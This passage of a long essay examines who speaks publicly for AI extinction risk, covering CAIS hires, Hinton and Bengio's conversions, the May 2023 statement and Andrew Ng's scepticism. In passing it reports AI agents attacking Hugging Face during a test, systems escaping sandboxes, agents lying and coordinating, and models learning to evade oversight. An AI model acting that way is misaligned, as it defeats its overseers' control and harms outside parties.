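A year later the post was still "especially tough" to fill, according to Howe, and the three media appearances he chose as highlights of 2024 were all Yudkowsky's. The team had missed its planned launch date for the new website, partly because it struggled to be both approachable and exact about an upsetting subject. Its members also disagreed about what persuades people. Senior staff knew how clever insiders misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach, so the team began testing messages. With money and a clear plan, MIRI had hired a team within months, but it had not found another spokesperson like Yudkowsky, or the very different one some critics wanted. Soares later took on part of the work.

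### The spokesman who lost his job

The Center for AI Safety hired a professional communicator in 2025, announcing in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* that Sherman would be its national spokesperson. He was a journalist who had won a Peabody Award and an Emmy, and he had also worked in advertising. He became alarmed about AI in 2023 and started a podcast, which gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in eighteen months. The center wanted him to reach people outside universities and government through video advertisements, new podcasts and local groups.

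He held the job only briefly. In *dirk's quick takes* on the EA Forum, dirk reported that the center had dismissed him for saying that the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the danger. Another user attributed the dismissal to a compilation of clips from his show. dirk was "extremely disappointed" and thought the center had given in to a pressure campaign and made its critics look right.

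The commenters disagreed about what Sherman had said. dirk treated it as a prediction about other people's behaviour. A critic summarised it as saying that people should burn down AI laboratories and that the laboratories' staff should go to jail for attempted murder. The critic argued that a public speaker has to consider the most unstable person listening, but did not claim that Sherman's remarks were illegal. dirk replied that the remarks contained no call for violence. Someone else suggested that people needed to say such things, but perhaps not while working for an organisation that has to build alliances and get laws passed.

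One commenter thought the center should not have hired Sherman if it was going to fire him for this. That seems fair, since his podcast was public and the center had quoted him in its own announcement as saying that AI would leave listeners' families "slaughtered". It evidently wanted somebody blunt, then found that opponents could use his bluntness against it. The case is also evidence against the view that media experience would solve the problem. Sherman had more of it than anyone else in this dispute. The remark he was fired for can be read two ways, much like Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes, but Sherman had an employer who could remove him.

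The center kept looking, and in an advertisement, *Head of Public Engagement*, it called public awareness the "single biggest bottleneck" in AI safety and made the new hire responsible for message discipline. On 8 June the Center for AI Safety (2026) gave a job with that title to Rochelle Nadhiri. She was a more conventional choice than a campaigning podcaster, a former executive at Meta and the share-trading company Robinhood with two decades of experience in communications and public affairs.

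### Professionals and influencers

Early in 2026 a former physicist who works on messaging at ControlAI, a group campaigning to ban superintelligence, published advice on LessWrong that might have helped Sherman. It divides public speakers into influencers, whom people follow for who they are, and professionals, whom people trust for what they know. It counts anyone who warns about AI on behalf of an organisation as a professional, who should explain the risk, answer questions about it, propose solutions and keep quiet about everything else.

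To avoid choosing a real controversy, the writer invented one about worms. In the example, an AI expert posts an angry opinion about worms, which changes nobody's mind and leads the half of the expert's followers who disagree to stop listening. Instead of arguing about AI, opponents in the industry tell politicians on the other side of the worm issue that everyone in AI safety is against worms. The writer warned that opponents would search hours of podcast transcripts for a slip and ignore any apology. As a real example, the writer described a conversation in which Hinton mentioned the invasion of the US Capitol to Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders, who probably agreed with him, paused awkwardly and changed the subject.

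Some readers thought this view was outdated. One said that influencers now shape elections, that trust in professionals has collapsed, and that scientists had already tried careful professionalism on climate change and vaccines. Another argued that audiences work out a speaker's politics anyway, and that an expert with an unpopular view does better to state it openly. A defender pointed to ControlAI's record, saying that more than a hundred British politicians had signed its statement on extinction risk.

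A third reader thought later events had made the advice outdated. About an hour before this reader commented, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had named effective altruism as an enemy during his department's dispute with Anthropic. The writer answered that the advice was for individual experts, many of whom, like the writer, had never been effective altruists. Individuals who follow it can avoid giving their opponents easy material, but they cannot stop a politician from grouping them with people who didn't follow it.

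In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. No communications department had put him forward, but he drew the fastest political response of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the company's safety researchers backed his account, and that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Politicians had seen much less capable AI in 2023, so Coxon's reception does not show that an insider would have done better than Yudkowsky at that time. But Coxon could speak about a leading AI company from the inside, which media training cannot teach.

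## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as alternative voices

While forum writers were discussing who might speak for AI risk instead of Yudkowsky, two of the most respected scientists in AI, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, started doing so on their own initiative. Both had spent decades working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Modern chatbots are neural networks. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, and journalists call the three the godfathers of AI.

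Hinton and Bengio came from outside the AI safety community. Both had encountered its main arguments years earlier and continued their research.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton took up neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he thought the work might succeed a century later. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built a network that could recognise common objects in photographs. Google paid $44 million for the company they started, and Hinton worked at Google for the next decade.

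Hinton knew the case for worrying about AI before he resigned from Google in 2023. In 2015 Nick Bostrom asked him why he was doing the research, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When a journalist asked whether people could control an AI, he compared it to a child controlling its parents. He thought a baby could control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but otherwise saw little precedent for less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Someone posted these remarks in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* (2023), the LessWrong thread about his resignation, and added that he seemed "more responsible now".

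Before 2022 Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Then Google and OpenAI built much larger language models, and he began to suspect that what went on inside them was in some ways better than what goes on in a brain. He was still at Google in March 2023 when CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

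The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May. He told the paper that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it. Hinton thought the article implied he had left in order to criticise Google. He wrote on Twitter the same day that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". He also told MIT Technology Review that his praise for the company would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*.

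In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) interviewed Hinton for The Spectator ten minutes after the story appeared. Hinton said it was as if aliens had landed and people had not noticed "because they speak very good English". He had been unable to sleep for months. In other interviews that week, he explained why a machine might seek power that nobody had meant to give it. More energy and more copies of itself would help an AI with almost any task, so a capable system could pursue these as subgoals whatever its makers had asked for.

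### Bengio changes his mind

Bengio had no company to resign from, and he announced his change of view in stages. He signed the pause letter in March 2023. In August, his *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* gave the fullest account either man wrote of how he came to worry. He was partly correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.

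Bengio wrote that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he had hardly thought about how people might misuse his work, because the results were so far from human ability. In 2019 he read an advance copy of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about losing control of very capable AI. He understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for him. He still expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and thought society would get large benefits long before then. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

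When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then seemed to him clearly better at reasoning, probably without using any new principle. He had been working for over two years on a method that might supply what was still missing. He therefore shortened his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

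Bengio also adopted an argument that Hinton had made in a talk at Cambridge in May. Computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can, so an AI that used only the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass human beings. Bengio put the rate of human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for about six and a half years to convey one gigabyte, which two computers can exchange in seconds.

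After reading more about safety, Bengio concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He found this painful because it made him question the value of his work, and he wrote about his 20-month-old grandson. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life, then learning you had been building a bomb. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

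Bengio's account complicates the search for a better messenger. Some LessWrong users wanted Russell in Yudkowsky's place, but when Bengio, one of the most influential people in the field, read Russell's book in 2019, he agreed that the issue deserved attention and changed nothing. ChatGPT prompted him to change within a few months, though he might have reacted differently to it if he had not read the book.

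### Why people might believe a convert

Hinton and Bengio had three advantages over a lifelong campaigner, and they did not have them in equal measure.

Hinton and Bengio were experts on only part of the question. Few people were better placed to judge how quickly neural networks were improving, and both had changed their minds about this. But Bengio had begun seriously studying whether anyone could control such systems only in 2023, and the question of what governments should do was even further from both men's work.

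Hinton and Bengio also spoke against their own interests, and people tend to trust those who stand to lose by what they say. The clearest example is Hinton, who gave up his job and expressed regret about the work that had made him famous, though at 75 he gave up less than a mid-career researcher would have. Bengio kept his university post but came to doubt the research programme on which he had built his identity. A suspicious listener could point out that Yudkowsky had nothing to lose by warning about AI again, since his institute existed to do so.

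Finally, they had visibly changed their minds. A warning is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to give it if there were no danger. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

A listener could learn more from Hinton's warning than from Yudkowsky's without thinking Hinton any cleverer, as some invented figures show. Suppose the listener puts the risk at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and thinks Yudkowsky would have sounded the alarm in 2023 with probability 0.99 if the danger was real and 0.95 if it wasn't. Hearing Yudkowsky raises the estimate to about 5.2%. The listener thinks a contented AI pioneer like Hinton would change his mind and warn of the danger with probability 0.3 if it was real and 0.06 if it wasn't. Hinton's warning therefore multiplies the odds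 by five, raising the estimate from 5% to about 21%.

Bengio's warning would raise the listener's estimate to about 57% if it were independent of Hinton's. It was not independent, because the same chatbots had alarmed both men and Bengio cited Hinton's reasoning. If Bengio's change of mind multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the estimate rises to 28%.

Yudkowsky was also a convert, since he had once hoped to build superhuman AI himself, but few people who saw him on television knew that. Bengio's change of mind is the best documented of the three because he published the intermediate steps, including his errors. A reader who shares his old opinion can see where his reasoning departs from their own. Experiments on source credibility would have to test whether audiences respond the way the arithmetic suggests.

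### How the forums received them

One commenter on *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* came close to declaring the search for a spokesperson over, writing that Hinton had suddenly become "the most high profile and credible public voice on AI risk". The commenter wanted someone from the alignment community to contact him and coordinate messaging. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had contacted him on Twitter almost at once, but nobody knew whether Hinton had seen the message or answered it.

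A commenter on the EA Forum hoped someone could get Hinton to talk for three hours or more with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. Both suggestions assumed that Hinton was a powerful ally who still needed briefing, and that he would want to coordinate his message with people he hardly knew.

Scene Wiki's *Geoff Hinton*, a collection of extracts from the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a remark that there were too many new believers in AI risk to list, and that readers should look at the names under the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which had Hinton and Bengio at the top.

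Some readers were less impressed. One thought Hinton was among the few people who could not claim that somebody else would have done his work. Another asked about his record as a forecaster, and the only prediction anyone cited was from 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. One commenter judged him mostly right about the technology, since AI now outperformed the average radiologist on many tasks, but completely wrong about the profession, which was as overworked as ever. Another thought the forecast would remain open until November 2026.

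Garfinkel had judged Yudkowsky by the same method a year earlier, and it reveals flaws in Hinton's record. Hinton expected AI to change hospitals sooner than it did, and he expected AI itself to improve more slowly than it did. He was now correcting the second mistake, so it does not straightforwardly count against his warning. But it shows that a founder of the field could misjudge its progress by decades, and LessWrong users who had been worried since the 2000s had reason to wonder why the public should wait for his approval before taking the risk seriously.

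The worry about false alarms applied to the converts too. Another EA Forum writer imagined that powerful AI took more than ten years to arrive, and that the scientists and officials who had staked their reputations on the warnings of 2023 lost them just as the real danger approached. A false alarm is harder for a Turing Award winner to survive than for a marginal figure.

### Disagreements with Yudkowsky

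Hinton estimated a much lower risk than Yudkowsky did. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%. Bengio gave no probability of disaster in his 2023 essay, and he objected to people who claimed to know the outcome. He wrote that "certainty of upcoming doom" was as incompatible with an open mind as dismissing other people's fears as science fiction.

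Bengio argued that a scientist should avoid claims he cannot support, but someone making decisions should guard against outcomes he cannot rule out, so uncertainty was not a reason for governments to wait. He cited two physicists who disagreed in 1939 about how to treat a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi thought the cautious course was to play it down, and Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take every precaution. Bengio's argument gives people who put the risk at 10% a reason to support strong measures without first accepting Yudkowsky's number, which many readers of the TIME article had not accepted.

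Hinton disagreed with Yudkowsky about the remedy more than Bengio did. He did not sign the pause letter, and Fortune (2023) reported that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" a few days after leaving Google. He told the New York Times that governments could not tell who was building AI in secret, though they could with nuclear weapons. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* he said it was "far too late" to stop AI. He wanted the best scientists to work on controlling it, and according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he urged students to notice how few people did so.

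Yet Hinton also told the New York Times that companies should not scale up their systems further until they knew whether they could control them, which is close to what the pause letter asked for. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposals either, so the two men agreed more about what was likely than their reputations suggest. Unlike Hinton in 2023, Yudkowsky thought he should demand unlikely measures anyway.

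This made Hinton an awkward replacement. Yudkowsky gave the people he convinced a demand, however extreme. Hinton was respected and afraid, but he admitted, "I'm not sure there is a solution." Campaigners for a treaty could cite him to show that the problem was serious, even as he told reporters that a treaty would not work.

Hinton later suggested, in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that developers should build AI to care about people as a mother cares about her baby. This was the exception he had mentioned in 2015. He argued that such a system would not rewrite its code to remove the instinct, because most mothers would never choose to switch theirs off. He did not explain how to build the instinct, and building it is much of the problem that alignment researchers have not solved.

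### LeCun and other dissenters

The New Statesman reported that LeCun, the third Turing laureate, thought the fears were entirely unfounded. He and Hinton had been friends for decades, and Hinton had taught him. On 28 May 2023, LeCun tweeted that Hinton's predictions about AI and jobs were "totally wrong". In a public debate that summer, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

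LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, so he was not speaking against his interests. That does not make him wrong, and nothing suggests he was insincere. Anyone who believes Hinton because of his expertise has to give LeCun's some weight too. In the invented example above, a pioneer stays calm with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.94 if it is not, so LeCun's calm multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.74. A listener who had reached 28% after hearing Hinton and Bengio would drop to about 23%.

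An expert's unchanged view of AI risk is weaker evidence than a change of mind, but it is still evidence. The public had heard from far fewer of the experts who were not alarmed than there were, because journalists rarely cover a professor whose views have stayed the same.

Even people who shared some of Hinton's worries found his account one-sided. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus complained that Hinton had told television viewers how intelligent the systems were without mentioning their stupid mistakes. One system had just reported an invented vote that made Liz Cheney Speaker of the House. Marcus objected to how Hinton, an authority on the technology, had described it, rather than to his tone, which was calm.

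Hinton and Bengio also did not change how hostile critics pictured people worried about AI risk. Critics could fit even a Turing laureate into the existing caricature. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) placed both men among "the AI safety people", in a passage about godlike machines, monsters from horror fiction and an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips. It added that this "sounds like science fiction, but these people are serious".

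### From converts to officials and campaigners

In November 2023, after the summit at Bletchley Park, Bengio took on a semi-official role when he was commissioned to lead an international scientific review of what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. Supporters compared the review to the UN's climate panel. It became the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. The post calls for the habits he had recommended in his essay, since a chair has to represent colleagues who disagree with him. But governments expect such a report to summarize the evidence, so he could not use it to campaign.

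Bengio also gave a TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, in April 2025 and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI people can trust. He is its co-president and scientific director. According to Nature's *It keeps me awake at night*, he was the first person to pass a million citations on Google Scholar.

By the autumn of 2026 Bengio sounded much more urgent. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from the same month, he set out to explain the incidents before saying what to do about them.

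In November, Bengio called for an end to the race for more capable systems in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He thought even safety researchers inside the companies were in some ways contributing to the race, and admitted that he "should have seen" the worst risks earlier. He compared today's training to policing a motorway with speed cameras, where drivers who are paid to arrive quickly learn where the cameras are and clever ones hack them. He wanted to train systems that behave as if someone were always watching. He also called himself an optimist by nature and told people not to despair.

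His position on development was now closer to Yudkowsky's than it had been in 2023, though he still didn't claim that disaster was certain. He had also lost some of the advantage of being a convert. By 2026 he had been warning about AI for over three years and ran an organisation that depended on people taking the danger seriously. New listeners would meet him as an advocate, and wouldn't know unless they looked it up that he had once been a professor who saw no cause for alarm.

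Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks, which gave journalists a credential they don't need to explain. He accepted the role LessWrong users had hoped he would take. In a documentary quoted by Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale", Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that his reputation made him a spokesperson, so he had a duty to use it for the cause.

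Hinton has also become more willing to call for specific measures. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with companies required to prove that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. He has said that it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" until people understand how to live with them. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. He did so while answering an attack by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on his past predictions, which include a well-known miss. LeCun had attacked him on similar grounds in 2023.

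### Hinton's politics

A commenter on Yudkowsky's TED talk and the ControlAI adviser both faulted Hinton for bringing politics into his warnings. There is little sign that many readers shared the complaint, but Hinton has made more political remarks. He blamed "the capitalist system" for the unemployment he expects AI to cause. He told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks and would "rather have the money". Asked who might come to their senses after an AI disaster, he named the world's leaders "except Trump", according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026).

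An American Republican who agrees with him about AI might well stop listening at that point. Hinton would presumably answer that he is saying what he believes, which is how Yudkowsky's defenders justified his remarks about airstrikes. But Hinton could ask for a regulator like the one for drugs without giving his opinion of the president, whereas Yudkowsky could not honestly describe his policy without mentioning force. Bengio talks about democracy and war but mostly doesn't name politicians, which makes him easier to quote in a divided legislature.

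Hinton still reaches leaders whom few people in the AI safety community could reach. Christiano, whom the EA Forum commenter had wanted him to meet, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Christiano warned that the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reported that Hinton called the prospect terrifying and said he would pass the warning on to a group of government leaders that Friday.

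That Friday the European Union's heads of government met informally in Dublin and discussed AI as a strategic subject in its own right for the first time. Hinton took part in the session on AI safety and AI's effects on society, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). In another session, the leaders and the head of the French AI company Mistral discussed how Europe could build more of its own models.

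## The one-sentence statement of May 2023 and the move to many signatories

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after Hinton's departure from Google became news, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories listed. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, told readers that the sentence was the full statement, not an extract.

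According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the introduction was more than twice as long as the statement. The introduction gives two purposes. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, which they can find difficult, and to create "common knowledge" of how many of them took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does.

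People can privately agree for years without knowing that others share their view. If a hundred professors worry about extinction, but each will say so only after twenty others have, nobody will speak first, and each may conclude that the other ninety-nine are unconcerned. A joint statement solves this, because people can sign in private and have their names published on the same day. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought AI researchers had been in roughly this position. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their fears only in private, and that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". The center first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the big laboratories, where some staff signed.

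### Who signed

More than 350 people had signed by the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, including Stuart Russell, whom some LessWrong users had wanted in Yudkowsky's place. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, and a former president of Estonia.

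Yudkowsky also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). A copy archived the next day lists him next to Nate Soares, hundreds of names below Hinton. The center sorted signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put Yudkowsky in the second group, along with the musician Grimes. It listed the podcaster Lex Fridman, who has a research post at MIT, as a scientist. A later version of the statement displays fifty names, but not Yudkowsky's.

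Yudkowsky had refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little. The new sentence asked for even less, but it contained almost nothing he could disagree with. The same was true for people with very different forecasts. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, had put the risk at 2%, according to a LessWrong commenter. Both he and Yudkowsky signed.

The most prominent absentee was Yann LeCun, and the press release noted that no leader from Meta, where he worked, had signed. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, and Nick Bostrom were also missing, and EA Forum users could only guess why. Some wondered whether Musk hadn't got round to signing, or whether the center had chosen not to ask someone so controversial. One thought his name would have doubled the publicity, and another answered that everyone already knew his opinion, so it was better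 for the coverage to focus on other people. Some guessed that Bostrom was keeping out of such efforts after a controversy earlier in the year over an email.

The center still had to decide whose names to publish. An academic complained on LessWrong that the site had stopped adding signatures before the announcement, so a famous person recruited late would not be listed. A volunteer replied that the center was checking people's work emails and deciding who met its "bar for name publication", since it thought the statement would carry more authority if every name was above a certain level. The community had no leadership that could appoint a spokesperson, but one small nonprofit could select several hundred because it needed only each person's permission to print their name.

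The list had an advantage for people who had spent the spring worrying about Yudkowsky, because opponents could no longer dismiss the concern by dismissing one man. A listener who distrusted Hinton's politics or Altman's motives could consider the other signatories. But journalists still chose whom to mention. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* named six signatories, the last of them Yudkowsky, whom it described as one of the most outspoken critics of AI.

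### What 22 words could not contain

Hendrycks told Roose that the center had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message. Fewer people would also have signed. If each of thirty proposals put off one in ten of the people who would otherwise have signed, and their objections were independent, only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, would remain, which is about fifteen of the 350 signatories. In practice people's objections overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but a LessWrong commenter was broadly right that a statement gets an impressive list of signatories by not saying much.

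The drawback was that the statement did not specify what its signatories wanted governments to do, such as pass a law, fund research or negotiate a treaty. Altman supported licences for companies that build the largest models and Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban, yet both signed.

It was also unclear what the signatories feared. One reader had seen the statement discussed in connection with deepfakes, autonomous weapons, designer pathogens and biased algorithms, but had heard nobody mention Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that wants to use the atoms in human bodies for something else. Another reader answered that several of these could contribute to extinction, for example if an AI used deepfakes to deceive people into helping it. A third was exasperated that people were stretching the word "extinction" to cover algorithmic bias. At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce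 Schneier, had not focused on the word. He wrote something like a retraction on his blog, explaining that he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war instead.

Even the statement's comparison with other risks caused argument. On the EA Forum, someone was surprised that the center had left out climate change, the one large risk on which the world was making real progress. Others thought the omission was sensible because, in the United States, the left would have taken a comparison with climate change as a sign of not caring enough about the issue, and the right as a sign that AI risk was equally political. A LessWrong user had already seen several people dismiss the statement because it left out climate change.

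The list of 350 experts also didn't show whether the signatories were most of the field or a small part of it. One commenter suggested asking them to rate the probability of each risk, and wanted a disclosure of who had taken money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had signed. The German magazine Spiegel covered the statement and added that researchers disagreed, citing LeCun. This annoyed one LessWrong user, but without a survey the magazine had little basis for saying anything else.

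The statement still had lasting uses. In a comment on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a signatory called it the most important statement on AI risk to date. The signatory almost always showed a slide with its full text and selected names in talks to charities, business leaders and officials, which a speaker could do without being famous.

### Whom to send to Andrew Ng

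Andrew Ng, a well-known sceptic, soon had questions that needed a person, not just a list of signatories, to answer them. Ng had led Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and co-founded the online teaching company Coursera, where many people learned machine learning from him. One LessWrong user thought his name was the most important one missing from the statement.

A week after the statement, Ng wrote in his newsletter letter *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected some of the signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, but still struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that AI had risks, such as bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, but thought it did far more good than harm. He cited Chris Manning, who thought a large, quiet majority of the field did not share the fears of the "loud AI Safety crowd", and the linguist Emily Bender,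 who called the talk of doom a distraction from harms such as surveillance and data theft. He also found merit in an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic. But he felt a responsibility to keep an open mind. He said he would talk to a few people who might have a thoughtful view of how AI could cause extinction and report back, and he asked his followers for names.

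Signatures from people he admired made Ng reconsider an idea he would otherwise have rejected, but the statement contained no argument for him to examine, so he looked for someone who could give him one.

Leon Lang reposted the request on LessWrong on 5 June, in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI* (Lang, 2023), and thought it would be valuable for somebody to find a way to reach Ng. One commenter replied that plenty of people, the commenter included, could do a fine job, but it would be a mess if they all tried at once. The commenter assumed Russell was not the right person, since Ng would already have been convinced if he were, and thought the same was plausibly true of Yudkowsky. To the commenter, Rob Miles, the YouTube educator, seemed the obvious choice for explaining things well, while Paul Christiano or Bengio might suit someone who wanted to hear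 from a working researcher.

The same commenter sketched what this person might say, starting from AutoGPT, a program that let a chatbot pursue a goal by itself over many steps. Its creator had told it to help humanity, and a few days later somebody else told it to destroy humanity. The destructive instruction raises the question of how powerful AI will become and how quickly society can adapt. The benevolent one raises the question of why an AI that is trying to help might go wrong. The commenter's answer was that human values are complicated and that AI systems tend to meet goals in ways nobody intended. One can then ask whether even a harmless order, such as fixing some code, could become dangerous. This was a better introduction for a sceptical engineer than anything in the statement, and it did not depend on who delivered it.

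Ng eventually talked to Hinton. Analytics India Magazine reported that they agreed AI researchers ought to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had, though Ng still opposed a pause. Nothing suggests that the forum's recommendations influenced his choice. He picked a peer whose work he already respected, and the skilled explainers on the commenter's list would probably have struggled to get a meeting with him.

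The conversation did not change Ng's mind, and by the end of October he was saying that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anybody can download and modify. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Hinton and Musk both responded, and that Musk said the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage". In a Halloween issue of his newsletter, Ng worried that exaggerated fears were driving young people away from the field.

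Ng had an open mind, a respectful invitation and about the most credible messenger available, but within five months he was more hostile to the warning in public than before. He is one person, and he had a professional stake in open AI development. Still, his case suggests that someone who already knows the field needs a persuasive account of how extinction would happen, even from an eminent visitor. Hinton and Ng were still discussing AI in public in August 2026, when they shared a conference stage in Las Vegas with the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. Hinton said there that it was "scary" that AI systems at leading companies had been escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

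### A warning about succeeding too early

Some supporters were jubilant about the statement. One wrote on the EA Forum that it had probably made the world much safer. In June another forum writer urged caution, fearing that the campaign had been "too successful too soon". Several people had commented on a draft of that post, including Ben Garfinkel, the critic of deference to Yudkowsky.

The writer mentioned in connection with Hinton and Bengio guessed that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty, but the public was hearing that the danger was urgent. The writer thought the most likely scenario was that AI would bring large benefits and some serious but ordinary harms over the next few years, and that the uproar of 2023 would look silly by 2028. The writer feared that the people behind the 2023 warnings would lose their credibility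 just as the real danger approached.

To prepare for this, the writer wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would come and that it might well take more than a decade. They should also explain that the subject could not wait, because the danger might come sooner, decisions taken now would have long consequences, and the work needed a lot of time. The writer advised them not to gloat, since they might lose the public argument again within five years, and not to mistake a list of senior names for general agreement. They should also stop antagonising the people who study present harms such as bias, because those people might end up looking right and their proposals for outside audits and legal liability overlapped with the advocates' own.

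The main reply was that AI would keep improving in the meantime. Even if the most powerful systems were twenty or thirty years off, the systems of 2033 would do impressive things, and few people would accuse the campaigners of 2023 of crying wolf. The writer called this a strong counterargument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader disagreed, arguing that impressive and useful systems would seem harmless, so people would say the "doomers" had delayed something wonderful. That reader also expected training on human feedback to keep chatbots from going rogue, so everything would look fine to anyone not thinking hard about the risk. Someone else pointed out that harms would continue, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently played a part in a suicide.

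By late 2026 the optimistic reply has held up better than the warning. AI has improved a great deal, and developers have not kept it reliably under control, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Hinton and Bengio have not become laughing stocks, and heads of government still ask for their advice. The warning has not been refuted, since it imagined the embarrassment happening in 2028 and was really about a delay of more than ten years. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey, and their median estimate for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, ten years after the statement. Even in a group inclined to worry, the median respondent thought a wait of more than a decade was about as likely as a shorter one.

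The backlash that followed was over the pause letter, not the one-sentence statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post from October 2025, thezvi, who had not signed the letter, considered it a mistake to have been glad that it existed. Opponents, thezvi wrote, had spent two years using the letter as a "club" against anyone who worried about future AI, by claiming that all such people had wanted a pause in 2023. thezvi thought the letter had also weakened the statement from the Center for AI Safety, which thezvi did sign. The letter was much easier to mock than the shorter statement because it demanded a six-month pause tied to a date that had since passed.

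### Company heads as messengers

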